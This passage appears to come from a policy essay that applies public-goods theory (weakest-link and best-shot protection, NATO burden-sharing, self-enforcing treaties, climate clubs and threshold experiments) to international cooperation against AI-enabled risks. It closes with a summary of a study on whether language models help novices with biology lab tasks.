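| The four strong states improve from 95% to 100% | 84% | 20% |
| The weak state improves from 20% to 60% | 88% | 60% |
| The weak state improves from 20% to 95% | 95% | 95% |

The minimum is the right measure only if attackers can find the weakest state and reach it. They may find it by reading its laws or by trial and error. If the five states' decisions are independent, an attacker who knows nothing about their screening and sends one order to each will get at least one through 84% of the time. But if police respond to the first refusal, the attacker effectively has one try, and the chance of success falls to 20%. Acting quickly on refused orders can therefore protect other countries even while one state remains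 weak.

Other states can also make it harder for attackers abroad to obtain dangerous goods from the weak state. If customs officers in those states intercepted half of the dangerous parcels sent from the weak state, an attacker ordering from abroad would see their chance of success fall from 80% to 40%. Border checks would not stop an attacker already working inside the weak state.

### Between the extremes

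In a 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer gave a formula for cases that lie between the sum and the minimum. It ranks the states' efforts from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The formula gives the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0. If half the attackers in the screening example know which state is weak and the other half choose at random, the five states stop 50% of attempts. The formula gives the same result with a weight of 0.6 on the weak state and 0.1 on each of the others. An improvement of one percentage point in the weak state therefore raises the overall rate by 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same improvement in any other state.

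Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call protection "weaker-link" when the smallest effort matters most, the second smallest matters next, and so on. In "better-shot" protection, the largest effort matters most and the order runs downward. They argue that these two forms describe international problems better than models in which only the smallest or only the largest effort counts. Their examples of weaker-link protection include precautions against computer viruses and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling. They class vaccine development as better-shot because a second vaccine can still be useful, as it was for polio.

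Free-riding can return under softer versions of the weakest-link rule. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link games, two states can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units, and each unit lowers the supplier's payoff by 2. If each supplies one unit, both receive a benefit of 4. If one supplies two units and the other none, both receive only 3. Full effort by both is a Nash equilibrium, but so are six other outcomes, including no effort by either. Cornes (2007) found a single equilibrium in a more general model of weaker-link goods, so the multiple equilibria here may partly reflect the fact that each state has only three options.

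The second game has the same costs, but the first unit of effort brings a larger share of the total benefit. If both states make full effort, each nets 4. Either could then get 4.5 by cutting its effort to one unit, so full effort by both is not an equilibrium. If neither state randomises, in each equilibrium one state supplies a single unit and nets 1, while the other supplies nothing and nets 3. States may therefore free-ride on a weaker-link measure when a modest effort by one of them already removes much of the danger.

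In every equilibrium of Arce and Sandler's better-shot game where neither state randomises, one state supplies two units and ends up worse off than the other, so each would prefer the other to supply them. Arce and Sandler suggest that political leadership, or a rule adopted before states know their roles, could settle which state does so.

### Large and small members of NATO

Alliance defence is the classic case of aggregate effort, since each member's forces help to deter an attack on all. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) set out to explain why large NATO members spent a greater share of their income on defence than small ones. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same costs of defence. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 100 units alone and Little Atlantis 30. Once they are allies, the 100 units protect both. Little Atlantis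 would not have paid for a 31st unit, so it now buys none.

This simple version ignores that free protection in effect makes Little Atlantis richer, and that it may spend part of the gain on more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the larger ally still tends to carry more than its share. They allow an exception for all-out war, when a country may value defence so highly that it doesn't cut back as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising.

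Their figures for 1964 fit the prediction loosely. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy of the 14 members they list, spent 7.7%, but it was fighting wars in its African colonies. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and its defence share is 0.49 across all 14 countries, and 0.73 without Portugal. European members were also closer to the Soviet forces than the United States was, so their lower spending is hard to explain by a lack of danger.

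Later researchers have looked for more direct evidence by testing whether a country spends less when its allies spend more. According to the preprint *Free Riding Reconsidered* (2023), recent work has found this response in NATO but has not shown how large it is or properly accounted for how each year's budget depends on earlier ones. Kuokstyte, in *Transatlantic security as a political economic challenge*, points out that people also call it free-riding when an ally misses an agreed spending target. The response to allies' spending is closer to what the theory describes, because a country can miss a target for other reasons, such as a recession or a lower estimate of the threat.

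The gap in defence spending remains wide. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, reports that the United States spent $2,244 per person on defence in 2024, against an average of $593 among European members. Much of the American money pays for forces with duties outside Europe, so the comparison overstates the US contribution to the shared good. For AI-enabled catastrophic risks, the theory suggests a few large states will pay for most of any protection that depends on states' combined contributions. A small state's low contribution may then be free-riding even if its officials take the danger seriously.

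### Smallpox and the last country

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett arranges public goods along a spectrum, from those that one country can supply to those, such as disease eradication, that need every country. Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated. While the virus circulated anywhere, a traveller could carry it to any other country, so countries that had been free of it for decades kept vaccinating.

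WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, according to WHO's official history. Countries where smallpox was still spreading paid about two-thirds of this, and foreign donors paid the rest. The world then saved more than $1 billion a year on vaccination, treatment and quarantine. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, although it had not had a case since 1949, so it could have paid for the whole campaign and recovered the money in about two years.

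The smallpox campaign nearly went without a budget. In 1966 WHO's member states approved its first $2.4 million with only two votes to spare, and it was often short of money afterwards. In a 2009 review of Barrett's book, Jonathan Anomaly argues that if the weakest state endangers everyone, rich countries have a reason to help it, but each also has a reason to let the others pay. He faults Barrett for ignoring this. Stopping the virus was a weakest-link problem, but raising the money to do so was a problem of aggregate effort.

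Ethiopia was the last country with smallpox to start an eradication programme, in 1971. Its health officials were more concerned about malaria, and the work relied heavily on foreign money and volunteers. Donors only needed the government to let the work go ahead, not to rank smallpox as highly as they did. The same approach could work for screening DNA orders in a state with more urgent problems. But smallpox had no animal host, so countries could stop vaccinating once the last chain of infection was broken. Screening has to continue indefinitely, and a human attacker, unlike a virus, can look for the weakest country.

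### Asteroids and the state that acts alone

Deflecting an asteroid is Barrett's example of a best-shot good. One country with a suitable spacecraft could save everyone, and if its own benefit exceeded the cost, it would have reason to act without waiting for partners. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small body orbiting an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The test cost roughly $325 million, and the United States paid nearly all of it.

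The argument is weaker for smaller asteroids, whose damage would be regional, because a best-shot good can be relied on only if a state able to provide it sees the harm as its own. Barrett told the Richmond Fed that medium-sized asteroids are the bigger risk because they are more common. One about 20 metres across exploded over Russia in 2013, damaging thousands of buildings and injuring as many as 1,500 people. In early 2025 astronomers briefly gave a larger one, 2024 YR4, about a 3% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, somewhere along a band from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. The band did not include the mainland United States. If the danger had not passed, the countries inside the band would have depended heavily on a foreign government's willingness to spend money on their behalf.

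### Defences that move an attack elsewhere

In all of these formulas, extra effort by one state never makes another worse off, but it can when the danger comes from people who choose their targets. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) compares two ways a pair of countries might respond to the same terrorist group.

If a country strengthens its defences at home, it gains 6, but both countries lose 4. Its own loss comes from the expense and the greater danger to its citizens abroad, and the other country's loss comes from attacks diverted there. If a country instead strikes the group's base, it loses 6, but both countries gain 4.

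| Who acts | Results of stronger defences at home | Results of a strike on the group's base |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| One country | 2 for the country that acts, −4 for the other | −2 for the country that acts, 4 for the other |
| Both countries | −2 for each | 2 for each |

Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but countries do too much in one and too little in the other. Each country does better by strengthening its own defences whatever the other does, so both overspend and each ends up with a payoff of −2. Neither will strike the terrorists' base, although each would gain 2 if both did. Arce and Sandler therefore class proactive measures against terrorists as better-shot goods.

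Sandler's evidence shows that terrorists switch methods. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, there were about 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but nearly 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. The evidence that attacks moved between countries is more circumstantial. Terrorists attacked American targets abroad 111 times in 1998 and 200 times in 2000, while there were no international terrorist attacks on US soil in either year. They may have been avoiding American defences, or they may have found it easier to operate closer to home.

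Governments can also defend too little. If most of the victims are foreign visitors, the host country gains little by protecting them. Sandler uses this to explain why Greece failed for decades to stop the group 17 November, which attacked American and other foreign targets. The group had killed 22 people before an accidental explosion led to the first arrests in 2002. A government that tolerates hackers who attack only foreigners has a similarly weak incentive to stop them.

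Partial cooperation may make matters worse. In one model, two governments share intelligence about which targets a group prefers but do not coordinate their defences. Each can then protect those targets more precisely and divert more attacks to the other. But sharing can also prevent attacks if police use the information to arrest the attackers before they strike.

### Sorting measures against AI-enabled risks

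Few measures fit one form perfectly, because inventing a protection and applying it are separate tasks.

| Measure | Nearest form | Reason | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Weaker link | Attackers can order from a careless state | Border checks, or a quick response to refused orders |
| Denying safe havens | Weaker link | One tolerant government can shelter groups that attack many countries | Other states block the group's payments and connections |
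| Patching software | Best shot to write the patch, weaker link to install it | One good patch works everywhere, but attackers look for machines without it | Operators isolate machines they cannot patch |
| Vaccines | Better shot to develop, aggregate effort to vaccinate | One success can help everyone, and each vaccinated person slows the spread | The country that makes the vaccine keeps it |
| Safety research | Better shot | Many developers could use one discovery | The discoverer keeps it secret, or others ignore it |
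| Incident reporting | Aggregate effort | Each report adds to what others know | The only early warning arises in a state that stays silent |
| Restraint in AI development | Between aggregate effort and weakest link | The answer depends on how rivals respond | Rivals slow down too, or speed up |

A state can therefore contribute generously to one part of a measure and neglect the other. One country may develop a vaccine and then hoard it, while another may never have discovered a serious software flaw but install every patch within a day. Patching also partly resembles Sandler's home defences, because a criminal gang that cannot break into one hospital may try the next. But patching one machine can also protect others, because attackers often use a compromised machine to reach more.

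Restraint in development is the hardest to classify. Suppose three states are each developing powerful AI, and each programme has an independent 2% chance of causing a loss of control in a given year. The chance of at least one such event is about 5.9%. If one state stops, it falls to about 4.0%, so restraint by a single state helps even if no other state follows. But if the other two respond by taking more risks, and the chance in each rises to 3%, the total returns to about 5.9%.

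Restraint is closer to a weakest-link good if any one state will eventually build the dangerous system whatever the others do, and closer to an aggregate-effort good if each additional programme adds its own risk and rivals don't change course. Hirshleifer's formula uses fixed weights, so it cannot capture how rivals react. Barrett covers mutual restraint in its own chapter, separate from the three forms.

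### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies the three forms to AI safety. In the paper, aggregate effort covers shared standards for safety assessment, weakest link covers basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI, and best shot covers breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification).

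Developers may move to countries with less burdensome rules, which would make applying standards a weakest-link problem. Writing the standards is closer to a best-shot problem, since one well-designed test could serve every country. The total effort matters most when many countries have to contribute different expertise or data.

Their more serious doubt concerns what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Work that makes AI safer may also make it more powerful, and some safety measures require advanced AI. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could help inspectors find dangerous behaviour and engineers build a better product. A government that publishes such work may therefore strengthen a rival. In the best-shot formula, everyone benefits automatically from the largest effort. But if the state making that effort keeps its results secret, other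 states benefit only from that state's safer systems, and their own developers' systems are no safer.

Blomquist and colleagues believe that some safety work can be separated from capability, including testing protocols, incident response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. They consider other work harder to separate, including technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), reliability improvements, and methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. They suggest sharing this second kind of work through trusted intermediaries or by disclosing methods selectively.

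The division into two lists is a judgment, and the boundary may move. When a test reveals where a model fails, its developer also learns what to improve. A method on the second list could greatly reduce danger while adding little to a model's capabilities. Governments deciding what to publish need an estimate of both the reduction in danger and the gain in capabilities, which the lists cannot provide.

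Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good spreads responsibility too widely, because a few companies and states control the most advanced systems. Those states may have enough at stake to pay for safety research whatever others do, as Big Atlantis pays for defence. Fear of helping a rival could explain why one of them keeps a new alignment method secret, but it would be a weak reason to withhold a shutdown procedure or a form for reporting accidents.

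## When joining an agreement pays

In the 20-state game, which had no treaty, each state was 0.7 better off not contributing, whatever the others did, so none contributed. A treaty lets its members decide together, which is enough to make some states contribute, though usually far fewer than would gain if all did. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) calculated how many states would contribute.

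Barrett's model has three stages. First, each state decides whether to join the agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing whichever option gives them more in total. Finally, each outsider decides on its own and doesn't contribute, because not contributing still saves it 0.7. He assumes that members keep their promises so that he can study the decision to join by itself.

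### Why four states join and a fifth stays out

As before, a contribution takes 1 from the contributor and gives every state 0.3. If k members contribute, each member gets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3k.

| Members | Do they contribute? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Yes | 5.0 | No outsiders |

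If three members all contributed, each would lose 0.1, so they agree to do nothing. With a fourth member, each would gain 0.2, so they all contribute. The treaty needs at least four members because membership must exceed the cost of contributing divided by the benefit each member gets from one contribution, which is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

If one of the four members leaves, the other three stop contributing, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.2, so it has reason to stay. An outsider that joined as the fifth member would help everyone else, but its own result would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. A treaty with five members is therefore unstable, because any member could leave and the other four would keep contributing. The four-member treaty is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

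The four members gain a total of 0.8 and the 16 outsiders a total of 19.2, so the world gains 20 out of a possible 100. Every state would rather stay outside if four others join, and the model cannot predict which four will.

A more valuable protection makes the treaty smaller. The table keeps the cost at 1 and changes only the benefit.

| Benefit of one contribution to each state | Members | World's gain | Gain if all 20 contributed |
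|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 22 | 220 |

Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, explains that each member stays in because it fears the treaty would collapse if it left. When the benefit is large, a few members can profitably keep cooperating without the rest, so the others can leave without causing a collapse. Barrett concludes that a treaty of this kind can include nearly every country only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

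Repeating the game does not help much, because cooperation is again limited to four states. Suppose that a state which has held back must contribute alone for one round before all the states resume contributing. In a world of four states, the three punishers each get 0.3 in that round. Resuming at once would give them only 0.2, so they will carry out the threat. In a world of five, resuming at once would give them 0.5, so they would rather forgive the offender. A state tempted to cheat can foresee this, so the threat does not deter it.

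For the same reason, Barrett worries more about states that never join than about members that cheat. At worst, a cheating member stops contributing, which is also what it would do if it left. A treaty that deters members from leaving will therefore deter them from cheating too.

In the model, all states are identical and have only two choices. Kolstad lets countries differ in size and finds that size does not change the incentive to join, although a treaty among large countries achieves more. When he also assumes that governments care about fairness and the total benefit to everyone, stable treaties in his model become smaller, but states outside them may contribute more on their own. The reason a fifth state stays out is therefore more important than the exact number four.

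### Minimum membership, trade and payments

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. In this game, only a minimum of four is credible. A minimum of 20 would give every state a reason to join if it were enforced, because any state that refused would block the treaty and get 0 instead of 5. But if 19 had ratified, they could drop the rule and proceed without the last state, for 4.7 each. The last state can foresee this and wait for its 5.7. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their rules require, and suggests that these rules usually help willing states act together and do little to deter free-riders.

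Trade restrictions can change the incentive to join. Suppose members stop some of their trade with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship costs each of the two states 0.1. If the other 19 states have joined, a state now gets 3.8 (5.7 minus 1.9) by staying out and 5 by joining. If only five others have joined, it gets 1 by staying out and −0.6 by joining, because as a member it would have to break off trade with 14 outsiders.

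The tipping point comes at 13 other members, when joining and staying out both give a state a payoff of 2.6. Above that number each state wants to join, and below it each wants to stay out. Universal membership and no membership are both stable, so the trade restriction has turned free-riding into an assurance problem. A minimum membership of 15 would now be useful, because no state would have to restrict its trade until 14 others were ready to do the same, and each would then be better off joining. The formulas behind this example come from a 2016 paper by Barrett, summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021).

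Payments work less well among similar states. Four members could pay each of the 16 outsiders 0.7 to contribute. Each payer would then net 2.2, up from 0.2 without the payments, but each recipient would net 5.7. Every state would therefore rather receive than pay, so states would free-ride on paying instead of on contributing. Barrett argues that payments by themselves therefore add almost nothing to what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. They are more useful for bringing in states that benefit less from the protection than others do.

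Another option is a deposit that states pay before contributing and forfeit if they hold back. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2016) describes a proposal of this kind by Gerber and Wichardt. In the 20-state game, a state would do better to contribute if holding back meant forfeiting more than 0.7. But states would first have to agree to pay the deposit, and some would prefer to leave that to others too.

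### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases. They differed greatly in how they treated countries that did not join.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Phase out the most harmful ozone-depleting substances | Cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in the first period |
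| States with obligations to cut | All members, with more time for developing countries | 35 countries |
| Consequence of staying out | Members may not trade in the controlled substances with outsiders | None |
| Membership | Nearly every country | The United States never ratified it, and Canada left |

Because of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt. Without the ban, manufacturers could also have moved production to countries outside the treaty.

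The trade ban was only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. By Barrett's analysis, the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, so these countries had no incentive to free-ride. The difficult part was making a ban attractive to poorer countries, and rich members paid for that through a fund. Montreal is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can bring reluctant countries into an agreement that others already want, but weaker evidence that they can persuade the first countries to cooperate.

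According to Barrett, Kyoto's negotiators concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected participation and enforcement. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could escape the penalty by leaving or by refusing a new target. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that Kyoto's emission limits were too generous, and that tightening them without fixing enforcement would not have helped. The ozone treaty did more for the climate than Kyoto did, because many ozone-depleting substances are also powerful greenhouse gases. In a lecture, Barrett (2016) called it the best climate agreement so far.

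The treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, offers a third model. Its members agreed on a technical standard for oil tankers, and coastal states had reason to keep noncompliant ships out of their ports. Shipowners had to comply to use those ports, and the standard became more valuable as more ports adopted it. This approach works only for products that must pass through other countries' territory or markets.

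### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and impose a tariff on all imports from non-members. Non-members would still benefit from a stable climate, which is a public good, but they would lose easy access to members' markets, which is a club good. In Nordhaus's simulations, even a small tariff could sustain a large club if the carbon price was modest.

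Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders will not retaliate against the club's tariffs. He has all countries agree in advance to a rule against retaliation, but a government facing a new tariff would be tempted to respond with its own, and the club's members know this. If outsiders can retaliate, the club either leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged or, at best, turns it into an assurance game. In that case, a failed attempt would reduce trade without increasing climate protection.

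In a laboratory experiment, players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Players were more likely to attempt the link under the single-vote rule, but more likely to make it work under the majority rule. Overall, groups did better with the majority rule, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good.

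Chen and Zeckhauser expect schemes that ask for equal effort, such as a uniform carbon price, to fail because a small state gains so little from its own contribution. They propose starting from what each state would do without an agreement and bargaining for improvements from there, which leaves small states contributing proportionally less. Small states have little reason to accept a larger share, though this may seem unfair to large ones.

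### Laboratory games about avoiding a catastrophe

Several experiments have used real money to test whether a known threshold for catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats their set-up, which put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. Over ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

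Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Players had a financial reason not to cooperate at 10%, because a group that contributed nothing would keep an average of €36 each, while a player who contributed a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. At 90%, contributing nothing would leave an average of only €4 each, but half the groups still failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their members paid for protection they did not get.

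The players in that game could see earlier contributions but could not negotiate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players propose a group target and pledge an amount before they contributed, but neither was binding. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players also had a €20 reserve that they could not spend on chips, so nobody went home in debt.

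When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than they had pledged. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine of ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had only a 7% chance of escaping it. On average, these ten groups proposed a total of 166 chips and bought 77.

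Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty players could tolerate. They reported on 500 students in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of five versions of the game. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions.

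| Range in which the threshold might lie | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column, calculated from the rules of the game, explains the sudden change. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. This is worth €1.50 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip is worth buying if the others do their part. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each chip lowers the chance by only five points and is worth €0.80 to the buyer. It is worth €8 to the whole group, but the buyer pays for it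 alone. In theory, a chip stops being worth its price to the buyer once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. Every group in the next two versions suffered the loss. Players did not stop contributing altogether, but when the range was widest, most bought either nothing or just the ten cheap chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this research, concludes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

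Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which students could lose €15, shows that a small change in incentives can make cooperation collapse, even when people understand the game and can talk beforehand. Because they held so much else constant, the result is more convincing than a comparison of two treaties would be. But the students' success rates cannot predict how often states will succeed. Kolstad warns that results for individuals do not necessarily apply to countries. Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and write penalties into a treaty. They also differ in wealth and power, and their officials answer to other people.

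Applying the results to AI also assumes that there is a threshold. Each additional badly secured laboratory or poorly tested model may instead add to the total risk, in which case the original 20-state game is the better guide. If there is a threshold, more research on where it lies would be valuable for other reasons, but modestly reducing the uncertainty might not change what governments do.

### Whether free-riding explains real inaction

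The people who lose from a country's policy are often not the people it protects. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues that conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free-riding between them. Coal companies and their workers lose from strict rules, while makers of clean technology and people exposed to climate damage gain. A country acts when the winners are politically stronger than the losers.

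Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty dealt with free-riding. The history of the Kyoto Protocol fits this claim. The United States rejected the treaty in 2001, which should have discouraged countries that feared carrying the burden alone, but the European Union and Japan still ratified it in 2002.

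They also argue that much of the evidence for free-riding would look the same if domestic conflict were the cause. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. People worried about free-riding could support the first condition, but so could an industry that opposed any limits and knew developing countries were unlikely to accept them.

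Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence does not contradict the theory of collective action. A free-rider holds back whatever others do, so if a government does not react when another country joins or leaves a treaty, that is evidence only against an assurance problem. The theory also allows for some action, since a large country may gain enough from its own emissions cuts to make some of them alone.

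Chen and Zeckhauser tested the theory's prediction about size on the pledges countries made before the 2015 Paris climate conference. Larger economies pledged considerably more in proportion to their national income, and neither vulnerability to climate change nor income per person altered the pattern. Domestic conflict does not obviously explain this, though pledges are only promises, and large countries may also face more pressure to make them. Chen and Zeckhauser also mention a 2012 finding by McLean and Stone that most countries that ratified Kyoto or restricted their emissions either belonged to the European Union or hoped for closer ties with it. Some governments may therefore have acted mainly to please a valuable partner.

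The dispute is therefore partly about whether free-riding has to explain why countries adopt policies or how strict those policies are. Aklin and Mildenberger have good evidence that a country's decision to adopt a policy often follows domestic politics, but this does not show that the policy is as strict as it would be if the country captured all the benefits. The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect on 27 January 2026 according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, provides a new test. If other countries now weaken their policies and cite the withdrawal, they probably had an assurance problem. If they carry on as before, both free-riding and domestic conflict remain possible explanations.

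### What voters want from other countries

Survey experiments can change what respondents believe about other countries while keeping domestic politics the same. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied citizens of the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluting countries, especially those breaking a treaty, with economic sanctions or public criticism.

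Other experiments have found that foreign effort matters more. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Respondents preferred agreements that included more countries, cost less and penalised members that broke the rules. In 2019 Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that a carbon tax of $50 to $70 per tonne could win majority support if the government returned the revenue to the public or spent it well, but only if other industrialised countries adopted similar taxes.

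These results are compatible. Many voters support some climate action whatever other countries do, but care more about other countries' efforts when a policy is expensive. However, none of the respondents had to pay the tax, and a government may listen more to an organised industry than to a majority with mild preferences.

Equivalent evidence on AI is scarce. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They randomly assigned respondents to read different arguments about an AI arms race, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers. This measures the effect of arguments, but doesn't show whether Americans would accept stricter rules at home if China had adopted them first. An experiment could test that by describing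 a specific rule, such as a three-month delay for safety tests, and separately varying how many rival countries had adopted it, whether inspectors had confirmed this, and how much the rule would cost domestic companies.

### Separating free-riding from domestic opposition in AI

A government that will not require companies to test their AI models for help with biological weapons may be leaving the work to other countries, or its AI companies may have blocked a rule that would benefit the country as a whole. Seeing whether the government adopts the rule after other countries do is a poor way to tell which explanation is right, because it would not necessarily respond in either case. Companies would have less reason to object if their foreign competitors faced the same costs, but a government that then adopted the rule could equally have had an assurance problem, meaning it was willing to require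 testing only if it expected other countries to do the same.

Compensation within the country is a better test of whether a government is free-riding or held back by domestic opposition. The treasury could pay the companies' testing costs, which would leave the cost to the country unchanged but remove much of the companies' reason to object. A free-riding government would still refuse the rule, because the country would still be paying for protection that mostly benefits others. If the government adopts the rule after the companies win compensation, domestic opposition was probably the obstacle. However, the payment has to cover lost sales as well as testing, or the companies will continue to resist.

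One can also compare the rule with another that costs the same companies about as much but protects only people at home, such as a requirement to prevent AI systems from defrauding domestic bank customers. Free-riding cannot explain a refusal to adopt the domestic rule, because no other country will supply the protection. A government that readily imposes the domestic rule and rejects only the one with benefits abroad is more likely to be free-riding or indifferent. The comparison is fair only if the public cares about both dangers to a similar degree, and fraud is much more familiar than an engineered epidemic.

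Comparing countries can also help distinguish free-riding from opposition by AI companies. Free-riding should be most common in small countries, while company opposition should be strongest where AI companies employ many people or pay a large share of taxes. If two countries are of similar size but only one has a large AI industry, and neither adopts a testing rule, company opposition cannot easily explain both cases.

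If a government drops its testing rule soon after an election, while foreign policies and the technology stay the same, the cause is probably domestic. Records of how officials reached the decision would also help identify the cause. An internal estimate that the rule would mainly protect foreigners would suggest free-riding or indifference, while drafts that became weaker after each meeting with companies would suggest domestic opposition.

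## Judging cooperation against AI-assisted biological attacks

A government that spends nothing on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks may believe that AI gives attackers little help. If it is right, it isn't free-riding, because there is little extra protection to provide. Researchers have tested this belief in a laboratory, but only with models that developers have since replaced.

### How much AI helps a novice

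*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus, using one not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

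Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial was too small for the lower rates they found. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

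Participants with AI did better on some lesser measures. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

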